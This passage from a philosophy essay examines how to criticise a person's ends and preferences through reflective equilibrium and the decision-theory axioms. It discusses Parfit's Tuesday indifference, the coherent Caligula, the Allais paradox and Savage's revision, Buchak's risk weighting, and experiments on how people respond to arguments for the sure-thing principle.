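Chappell replies that Indy seems reasonable only because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. If we locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. So his preference may depend on how the pain feels, not on the date. To test indifference to Tuesday pain as such, Chappell imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day and who discounts pain only because he believes it falls on a Tuesday. Convincing him that it was Wednesday wouldn't change how bad the pain felt.

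Chappell then has Indy choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. During the Tuesday suffering, a machine would make him believe that it is Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays must choose Tuesday, and Chappell says that if Indy does so, his apparent reasonableness was an illusion. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all.

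| Version of the man | Does he mind pain on Tuesday? | Does a check over time catch him? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's | Yes | Yes |
| Street's Indy | No, he is detached from it | No |
| Chappell's | Only if he thinks it is another day | No |

Chappell shows that Street made indifference to Tuesdays look sane by taking away the suffering. But Street could accept that Indy would choose Tuesday and still deny that this makes him irrational. Chappell replies only that the choice seems as irrational as ever. Most readers will probably agree with him, but Indy's preferences are consistent in Chappell's version of the case.

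The philosopher David Sobel offers Humeans another way to criticise Parfit's man. He thinks that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will want the agony to stop, so on Monday he has a reason to avoid it. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that this requires too much. Suppose you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. On Sobel's principle, you now have a reason to work towards getting rich, even if you can't see what is attractive about such a life. Sobel says that people who follow the principle serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns should count now.

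### Arbitrary lines

Parfit objects that the date gives the man no reason to prefer agony, and that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational". His objection doesn't depend on the man changing his mind on Tuesday. He makes the same objection to a man who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of his home but very little about anyone farther away. This man will give generously to flood victims within the mile but not to those a mile and a quarter away, because he cares less about them and not because he is limiting how much he gives to charity.

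Parfit objects when people treat equally bad pains differently because of where or when they occur. He doesn't think odd tastes are irrational, such as loving cold showers or being unable to bear the sound of squeaking chalk. He quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who would like there to be parsley on the moon, and calls this wish "an excellent whim".

Some people defend this by comparing goals with scientific theories. We would reject a theory of gravity that made an exception for Tuesdays if a simpler theory fitted the evidence equally well, so perhaps we should also reject goals with such exceptions. A Humean can answer that goals, unlike theories, aren't descriptions of the world. Parfit's argument doesn't depend on the comparison, but it does require a judgement about which differences between pains matter, just as Broome's justifiers required one about which differences between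 outcomes matter.

That judgement isn't always easy. An observant Jew who refuses an operation on a Saturday also treats one day of the week as special, but she can explain what is special about it. A patriot may care more about people just inside the border than about people just outside it. Parfit doesn't think it irrational to care more about one's own community, and the border may mark where a community ends. Presumably some people would say the same about a one-mile circle if they had grown up in a village of that size.

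The objection also does not apply to many terrible values. A man who wanted everyone to suffer equally would draw no arbitrary lines. The objection may not apply even to complete selfishness, because Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but perhaps not irrational. To criticise the man who wants universal suffering, we need Parfit's broader claim that it is irrational to desire something worth avoiding.

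### Coherent eccentrics

Several philosophers have imagined people with bizarre ends who make no mistakes about the facts and have no conflicting attitudes. Rawls described an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Unlike Talia, who couldn't be bothered to keep track of the number, he counts carefully. Rawls thought we would first look for some other explanation, such as a neurosis, but that if counting grass really suits the man's nature, it is what is good for him.

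Gibbard imagines more disturbing cases. One is an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Another is a coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than be plump enough to live. Gibbard stipulates that she knows all the facts and isn't in conflict with herself, whereas people who have anorexia are often mistaken about their own bodies or want to recover.

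Suppose Caligula tests his values by wide reflective equilibrium. He judges that each act of torture he has seen was worth doing, and his principle is that more suffering is always better. He reads Kant and Mill and finds their arguments unpersuasive because they rely on judgements he doesn't share. If he takes Knight's advice and watches a film about his victims' lives, he enjoys it. He passes the test without having to revise any of his judgements or his principle.

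Caligula's aim fails when we test it by our own reflection, because hardly anyone can fit the judgement that torture is worth doing for its own sake into the rest of what they believe. Thomas Scanlon argues that we can accept that someone has reflected conscientiously without accepting that his principles are justified, or even that he is justified in holding them. We should find out where his reflection diverged from ours, and ask whether we would now change our minds. In Caligula's case, we would trace the disagreement to his first judgements about torture, and we wouldn't change ours.

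The coherent anorexic fails in the same way. Gibbard holds that when we call a choice irrational, we express acceptance of norms that forbid it. We can therefore call hers irrational without finding any conflict in her attitudes. The grass counter is a harder case because some people will think he is wasting his life, while others will agree with Rawls that he has found what suits him.

Other people can reflect on someone's ends and reject some that he accepts, but the result depends on who does the reflecting. Caligula could test our concern for strangers against his own principles and reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares people who start with an unshakeable commitment to random killing with a scientist who is unshakeably committed to creationism. If the scientist reaches absurd conclusions, we don't blame scientific procedure. The comparison helps defend the method,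 but it gives Caligula no reason to reconsider.

Street accepts that Caligula would have reason to torture people, and tries to make this easier to believe. She points out that the requirements of perfect coherence are so strict that probably no human being with such an aim could meet them. If we imagined Caligula in enough detail, he might seem less like a wicked man and more like a member of another species. She adds that we would still have every reason to stop him.

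She also challenges anyone who thinks that Caligula is missing a truth that doesn't depend on what anybody values. Many sets of values are coherent, and she argues that people who insist theirs is the true one are like someone who insists without evidence that he has won the New York Lottery. The comparison assumes that each set is about equally likely to be true. We know this about lottery tickets because we know how the draw works, but we don't know it about values. Someone who is certain that torture is bad won't think Caligula's values are as likely to be true as any others. But Caligula can be just as certain that torture is good, so our confidence gives him no reason to change his mind.

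### Would everyone agree in the end?

Caligula would be less of a problem if nobody could remain like him after enough reflection. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that something is desirable in itself only if everyone would want it once their desires were beyond reasoned criticism. He hoped that as people became better at critical thinking and religious influence declined, their moral beliefs would converge, and so would their desires.

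Smith needed every possible ideal reasoner to converge, so a single coherent Caligula would be a counterexample. Agreement among everyone who actually exists isn't enough. Smith imagines that everyone alive wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be an accident, since there could have been people who all wanted something else.

Smith now thinks that his argument failed. He describes two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are thinly disguised versions of Singer and Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, which means roughly that he judges actions by principles nobody could reasonably reject. If both are ideal reasoners, then ideal reasoners don't converge. Even if one of them started from premises that don't deserve belief,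 we couldn't tell which one without already knowing what is desirable.

This is the "garbage in, garbage out" problem, which Smith credits to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. In 1994 he tried to avoid it by saying that people who fail to converge are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't explain what either was without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. Stubborn and principled people may behave in exactly the same way, and we tend to choose between the two descriptions according to whether we think the person is right.

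Agreement among thoughtful people is some evidence for Smith's hope, but most people have similar bodies, need one another's help and grow up hearing similar advice. This could explain why they agree about torture, even if possible beings with different histories would not. Persistent disagreement isn't decisive evidence against his hope, because nobody has finished the process of reflection. Singer and Scanlon might agree after another thousand years of argument, though Smith no longer has a reason to expect it.

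He still defends the conclusion, but now argues for it from the nature of agency instead of from reflective equilibrium. He says an agent is something with the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy its desires in it, so we can rank agents by how fully and reliably they have and exercise these capacities. He thinks it follows that every reflective agent is subject to the same moral requirements. In other work he has argued that an ideal agent would want to protect these capacities in others as well as in himself. The difficult step is from protecting his own capacities to protecting other people's. Caligula must keep his own knowledge and skill if he is to go on torturing people, but it is much less clear why wanting to destroy theirs would make him a worse agent.

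## Using the two checks together

A person can satisfy every axiom and still give up one of her ends when she reflects on it, or reflect carefully and keep preferences that break an axiom.

| | Values survive reflection | Values don't survive reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences satisfy the axioms | Anna, choosing between the bus and her bicycle | Nadia, after she put a huge but finite value on ruining Martin |
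| Preferences violate an axiom | Ingrid, who studies the case for independence and rejects it | A car buyer who wants a radio only as part of a larger bill |

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) discusses Savage's example of the car buyer. He is about to pay $2,134.56 for a car and is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41. The difference seems small. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Either way, he would end up with the same car, radio and bank balance, so his preferences conflict. When he notices this, he no longer wants the radio.

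Ingrid's position is possible even though reflective equilibrium is itself a kind of consistency. She would contradict herself only if she accepted the independence axiom while holding preferences that break it. If she accepts a weaker principle instead, her judgements and principles can fit together.

A person's place in the table also depends on who does the reflecting. The coherent Caligula keeps his aim when he reflects on it himself, which puts him next to Anna, but he belongs with Nadia if we test his aim against our own judgements.

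### The Allais choices

Ingrid's reason for rejecting independence comes from Allais. In May 1952, at a conference in Paris where Savage was presenting his axioms, Allais asked him over lunch to make two choices. This is the version Savage later published, with the chance of each prize:

| Gamble | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
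| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He thought many people would do the same, and he could see why. Gamble 1 offers a large fortune for certain, and a chance of a very large one doesn't seem worth even a small risk of missing out on it. Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly the same chance of winning, so it seems better to take the bigger prize.

No utility function fits both choices. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of a, and $2,500,000 a utility of b. If he prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

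a > 0.1b + 0.89a, and so 0.11a > 0.1b.

If he prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.1b > 0.11a.

These can't both be true, whatever a and b are. Anyone who made these choices would therefore break the axioms, however much or little they cared about money.

### How Savage changed his mind

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage explained how he had reconsidered. He imagined running the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

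| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 the same as Gamble 2. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, and he found that he wouldn't. So he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but he now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, the reverse of his answer at lunch. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original choices.

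He relied on what he called the *sure-thing principle*. If you prefer one option assuming that some event happens, and are indifferent assuming that it doesn't, you should prefer that option now, provided you think the event is possible.

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct what went on in his mind. He starts with his lunchtime preference for Gamble 4. He then finds that he prefers Gamble 3 if one of the first eleven tickets wins and is indifferent if none of them does, and he reasons from this to an overall preference for Gamble 3. He now has two opposite preferences, and the older one fades. Only the step to the overall preference is reasoning. His preference about the eleven tickets is a gut reaction, as his answer at lunch was, and he notices that the old preference has gone without having argued himself out of it.

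Broome doubts whether people can reason their way to satisfying the axioms. You might believe that rationality requires transitive preferences and still not know how to acquire them, and Broome thinks reasoning can produce a new attitude but can't remove an old one. Savage avoids this difficulty by thinking about the gambles themselves, not about what rationality requires, and leaving the old preference to disappear by itself.

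But Dietrich and colleagues can't find anything wrong with how he formed his original preference for Gamble 4. He knew the prizes and the probabilities, he reasoned without error, and his self-control didn't fail. The main difference was how he pictured the gambles. At first he compared a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing with an 89 per cent chance, and the gap seemed negligible. When he pictured the gambles as tickets instead, he noticed the one that would cost him $500,000. He trusted the preference he formed while looking at tickets, perhaps because his own theory describes choices in that way. Somebody else might trust the preference she formed from the percentages, or find that it came back whenever she saw them.

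The car buyer's case is similar. Savage thinks the buyer's mistake was to be tempted by the radio. But the buyer would be equally consistent if he instead became willing to spend $93.85 on a radio for a car he already owned.

### Keeping the choices and rejecting the axiom

Allais thought that his choices were reasonable and that the axiom was wrong. According to Heukelom's *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014), Allais and Savage also disagreed about what an axiom is. Savage thought of axioms as general characterisations, while Allais treated each one as an exact empirical claim that observations could refute directly. This may be why a counterexample that seemed decisive to Allais only prompted Savage to re-examine his own preferences.

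Ingrid can get a replacement for independence from Buchak's theory, in which people have attitudes to risk as well as probabilities and utilities. To value a gamble, an agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome. She then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r expresses her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives less weight than expected utility does to improvements she might not get.

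Suppose Ingrid uses r(p) = p² and her utilities for nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 10 and 20. For Gamble 2, she counts 0.99² × 10 for the 99 per cent chance of getting at least $500,000, and adds 0.1² × 10 for the 10 per cent chance of getting $2,500,000 instead.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Ingrid's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 9.901 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

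An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would choose Gambles 2 and 4. Ingrid chooses 1 and 4, as Allais would, and she can apply her rule to every other gamble too. Her preferences are transitive and far from arbitrary.

Buchak's theory doesn't make ends any easier to criticise, because it restricts utilities no more than the standard theory does. Hume's man can put his own utilities into her formula. Weakening independence permits more attitudes to risk but doesn't exclude any ends.

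### What people do when they see the conflict

Savage was only one person, and he had a theory to defend. Mongin (2017) describes a short series of papers from the 1970s, inspired by Allais, in which researchers tried to find the reasons behind people's choices and claimed to draw conclusions about what is rational. He thinks decision theorists should revive this forgotten approach.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published a related experiment in 1974. They gave 29 people the Allais gambles, and 59 per cent made Allais's choices. These people then read an argument for Savage's position by a fictional Dr S. The others, whose choices had satisfied the axiom, read an argument for Allais's position by a fictional Dr A. When everyone could choose again, most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. But the choices were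 hypothetical, and with so few people the results weren't statistically significant.

A more recent experiment at the University of Osnabrück used the same design with 147 people, who could win real money. At first, 60 of them violated the sure-thing principle. After reading the argument for the principle, 32 of these changed their choices to comply. Of the 87 who had complied from the start, 31 switched to Allais's choices after reading the argument for them, so the total number of violations hardly changed.

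The pattern of violations did change. Before the arguments, about as many people violated the principle in the direction Allais defended as in the opposite direction. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in Allais's direction. Nobody seems to have a good argument for the opposite choices, and most of the people who had made them gave them up. Reflection seems to have removed many careless answers, but it didn't make people agree with Savage.

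Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people to pick general rules that they wanted their choices to follow, and 83 per cent picked the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of those people then violated it when choosing between lotteries. The researchers showed people each conflict and let them change their choices or drop the rule. Of those with a conflict, 34 per cent changed their choices and 16 per cent dropped the rule.

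Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that most violations are mistakes. Twice as many people gave up their choices as gave up the rule, which supports this, but about half did neither. Their subjects accepted the rule in general terms, before seeing which choices it would forbid. People can easily accept a rule like this without realising what it implies, and then the later choice may be the better guide to what they think. The people in Osnabrück read arguments about the specific gambles they faced, which may partly explain why the principle did less well there.

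### Putting the axioms among the things to be adjusted

We could combine the checks by treating the axioms as some of the principles that a person adjusts in reflective equilibrium. If her preferences break an axiom, she knows she has something to reconsider, and she decides what to change in light of everything else she thinks. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has a roughly similar definition of rationality, on which behaviour is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing it analysed.

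The axioms don't settle which preference to change, and using the two checks together would help with that. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, discusses Daniel Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges, which she immediately regrets. She prefers cake to fruit when the cake is in front of her. She could become consistent by eating fruit or by no longer caring about her health. Her regret and her general concern for her health are reasons to think the preference for cake is the one to correct.

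Brun (2009), in *Wer hat ein Problem mit irrationalen Präferenzen?* ("Who has a problem with irrational preferences?"), similarly treats violating the axioms as only one way a preference can go wrong. A preference may also clash with what the person would prefer to prefer. She may also be strongly drawn to something she doesn't think much of, or that wouldn't satisfy her if she got it. A preference for the cake might have all three of these other problems.

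If we combine the checks like this, breaking an axiom is no longer enough to make someone irrational. Ingrid can reject independence after careful thought, but someone else can also reject transitivity out of stubbornness. By Gilboa's definition, a person who keeps the Allais choices only because she didn't understand the explanation also counts as rational. Savage wouldn't have accepted this, because he regarded the sure-thing principle as something like a law of logic. Dietrich and colleagues think he was entitled to keep defending it to people who had rejected it after careful reflection.

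### Judging ends before assigning utilities

Alternatively, a person could decide by reflection which ends are worth having, assign utilities to those, and then apply the axioms. Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism and envy works rather like this, though he was adding up the preferences of many people. This approach has the advantage of ruling out Caligula's ends before we calculate anything. It assumes that we do the reflecting, because Caligula would approve of his own ends.

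Expected-utility theory can't screen ends itself. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the theory for having no account of how people reason about their preferences. Brun describes the theory's task more narrowly, as working out which further preferences follow from the preferences and beliefs a person already has. If that is its task, the omission isn't a defect, but anyone who uses the theory still needs some other way to judge ends.

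Screening ends one at a time can miss insane values, because the weights can be insane even if the ends aren't. Suppose Colin enjoys his friends' company, wants to stay healthy and collects paperclips. There is nothing wrong with any of these ends. But if he assigns a utility of 1 to a friend's life and 1,000 to a paperclip, he will let a friend die rather than lose a paperclip. Nadia's conclusion about revenge also depended on weight.

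We would therefore have to screen comparisons between ends as well, and there are too many to consider them all. A person could reflect on a few simple comparisons and use the axioms to extend them to complicated cases, but the results may shock her. Carl thought it harmless to value each extra year of happy life as much as the last, until he found that this committed him to giving up a guaranteed good for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a much larger one. He would want to reconsider how he values those years, so he can't finish judging his ends before he starts to calculate.

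### Goodness in place of utility

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood proposes a more drastic change. He thinks a rational agent should maximise expected *goodness*, which is calculated without using her preferences. She considers various hypotheses about how good an option is, multiplies its goodness under each hypothesis by her confidence in that hypothesis, and adds up the results. If she is 50 per cent confident that an option has a goodness of 0 and 50 per cent confident that it has a goodness of 10, its expected goodness is 5.

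He reaches this view by asking what a preference is. If preferences are likings, they needn't produce any consistent ranking. I can like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, and there is nothing irrational about that.

A preference might instead be a conditional choice, a decision to take one thing rather than another if you take either. But a reasonable choice may depend on what else is available. Suppose an army career and a church career are so different that neither is better, though they aren't equally good either. A rational person could choose either. Then a second army career becomes available, identical to the first except that it pays $500 more. She can still reasonably choose the church, but not the lower-paid army career. So she now ranks the church above that career, although she didn't when they were the only two options. No utility function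 can represent this if each career has the same utility whatever the alternatives are.

The remaining possibility is that a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, but sometimes a person should choose the option she thinks is probably worse. Suppose a woman thinks A is slightly more likely than not to be better than B. She also thinks that if A is better, it is only slightly better, whereas if B is better, it is far better. She should choose B. Her choice should depend on how good she expects each option to be, and Wedgwood concludes that once we know this, we no longer need preferences or utility.

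Consistency then follows almost automatically. If her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and she expects A to be better than B and B to be better than C, she must expect A to be better than C. We can also criticise Hume's man directly. Either he believes that the destruction of the world is better than a scratch, which is absurd, or he doesn't believe it and is acting against his own judgement.

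But if Caligula does believe that torture is good, we still have to say why that belief is irrational. Wedgwood requires an agent to have *rational* degrees of belief about goodness, but Caligula is as confident that torture is good as we are that it is bad. If we test his belief by reflective equilibrium, we again have to decide who should do the reflecting. The proposal rightly locates the fault in his beliefs about goodness, but we need a theory of evidence about value to explain what is wrong with them.

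Wedgwood admits another problem, which is that it seems reasonable to be cautious about any familiar kind of good. Someone might take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble has the higher expectation. To avoid calling her irrational, he says we should maximise a special kind of goodness, *choiceworthiness*, which we have to define to suit a theory of rational choice. It sometimes leaves two options unranked, and an option's choiceworthiness can depend on the alternatives, as the careers example requires. He says a full account of it needs much more work.

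Until we have that account, choiceworthiness may become as empty as transitivity did when people could distinguish outcomes however they liked. If we adjust choiceworthiness whenever a sensible person seems to choose something other than the maximum, the rule to maximise it will exclude only choices we had already decided were not sensible.

### Can reflection justify the axioms?

Many people accept the axioms because the axioms fit their judgements about which choices are sensible, much as Goodman thought we accept a rule of inference because it fits inferences we accept. But some of those judgements are about the Allais choices. If Ingrid finds those choices sensible, she seems to have evidence against independence, and it would be odd to dismiss that evidence because it conflicts with independence.

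Brun argues that reflective equilibrium doesn't settle the matter by itself. Under this method, we can't treat people's preferences as automatically rational or throw out all our judgements about rational preference. So if psychologists find that people regularly violate an axiom, we can't infer that the axiom is wrong without making further claims about what rationality, preferences and beliefs are. For example, a preference someone keeps after hearing the other side may deserve more weight than one formed casually, but we would have to argue for that claim.

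Principles and judgements can support each other in this way without a vicious circle, provided nobody counts the same support twice. Citing Savage's revised preference for Gamble 3 as evidence for the sure-thing principle would count support twice, because he used the principle to reach that preference. He didn't use the principle to decide that he would rather have $500,000 for certain than ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, but that preference doesn't support the principle either, because Allais could share it and still choose Gamble 4.

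Some people object that judgements about which option to choose shouldn't count as support for principles. Judging that Ingrid should take Gamble 1, they say, is just judging that she has decisive reasons to take it. Any force the judgement has must come from those reasons, so we ought to examine them rather than count the judgement as extra evidence. Otherwise we are like a man who can't work out the odds of a casino game, feels strongly that he should play it, and infers that he will probably win.

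According to this objection, Ingrid's judgement is useful only because it helps us find her reasons. She might say that she would torment herself for years if she took Gamble 2 and won nothing, knowing that she could have had $500,000 for certain. We can then ask whether this is a good reason. If it is, "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" may be a different outcome from simply winning nothing, and her choices may satisfy the axioms. She might instead say only that her choices feel right, and that the feeling responds to a reason she can't put into words. The objectors answer that nobody has shown that such feelings are a reliable sign of good reasons.

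This objection is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects an axiom on the strength of a feeling, but it also undermines the money-pump argument for the axioms. A money pump shows that a pattern of choices turns out badly, without showing what is wrong with any of the preferences behind it. The objection does less damage to the reflective-equilibrium check as a test of ends, because the claim that agony is worth avoiding is the sort of reason the objectors want us to look for, rather than a judgement about which option to choose.

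### Keeping the checks apart

Worsnip gives consistency a separate role in deliberation. As Daoust explains Worsnip's view in *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, a person should first rule out incoherent combinations of attitudes and then consider the merits of the coherent ones. Similarly, someone planning an evening might rule out the plan of drinking at the party and then driving home, and then decide whether they would rather drink or drive.

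Hume's man could apply this procedure to his conflicting preferences about destruction, a headache and a scratch. He can't keep them all, so he has to reflect on which to give up. If he reflects well, he will give up preferring destruction to a scratch.

Daoust objects that this is bad advice for people who can't correct all their faults. He imagines a woman who knows that some claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true but can't bring her confidence in it below 80 per cent. How confident should she be that the claim is false? To be consistent, she would have to say 20 per cent. But suppose we measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance between her confidence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. At 20 per cent, her expected inaccuracy about the claim's being false is

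0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.28.

If she is 40 per cent confident that the claim is false, which matches the evidence, the expected squared error of that confidence is only 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. She does better to be 80 per cent confident that the claim is true and 40 per cent confident that it is false, although these add up to more than 100 per cent. Daoust concludes that we shouldn't always study coherence separately from how well people respond to reasons.

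The same thing can happen with ends. Suppose Hume's man can't stop preferring the end of the world to a scratch. If he makes his other preferences consistent with this one, he may stop preferring a headache to an even chance of the world's destruction. He will then take that chance to avoid a headache whenever someone offers it. It would be better for everyone if he stayed inconsistent. This is a reason to use both checks before advising him, while keeping them separate. To see that consistency would make him more dangerous, we need to know both that his preferences conflict and that one of them is appalling.
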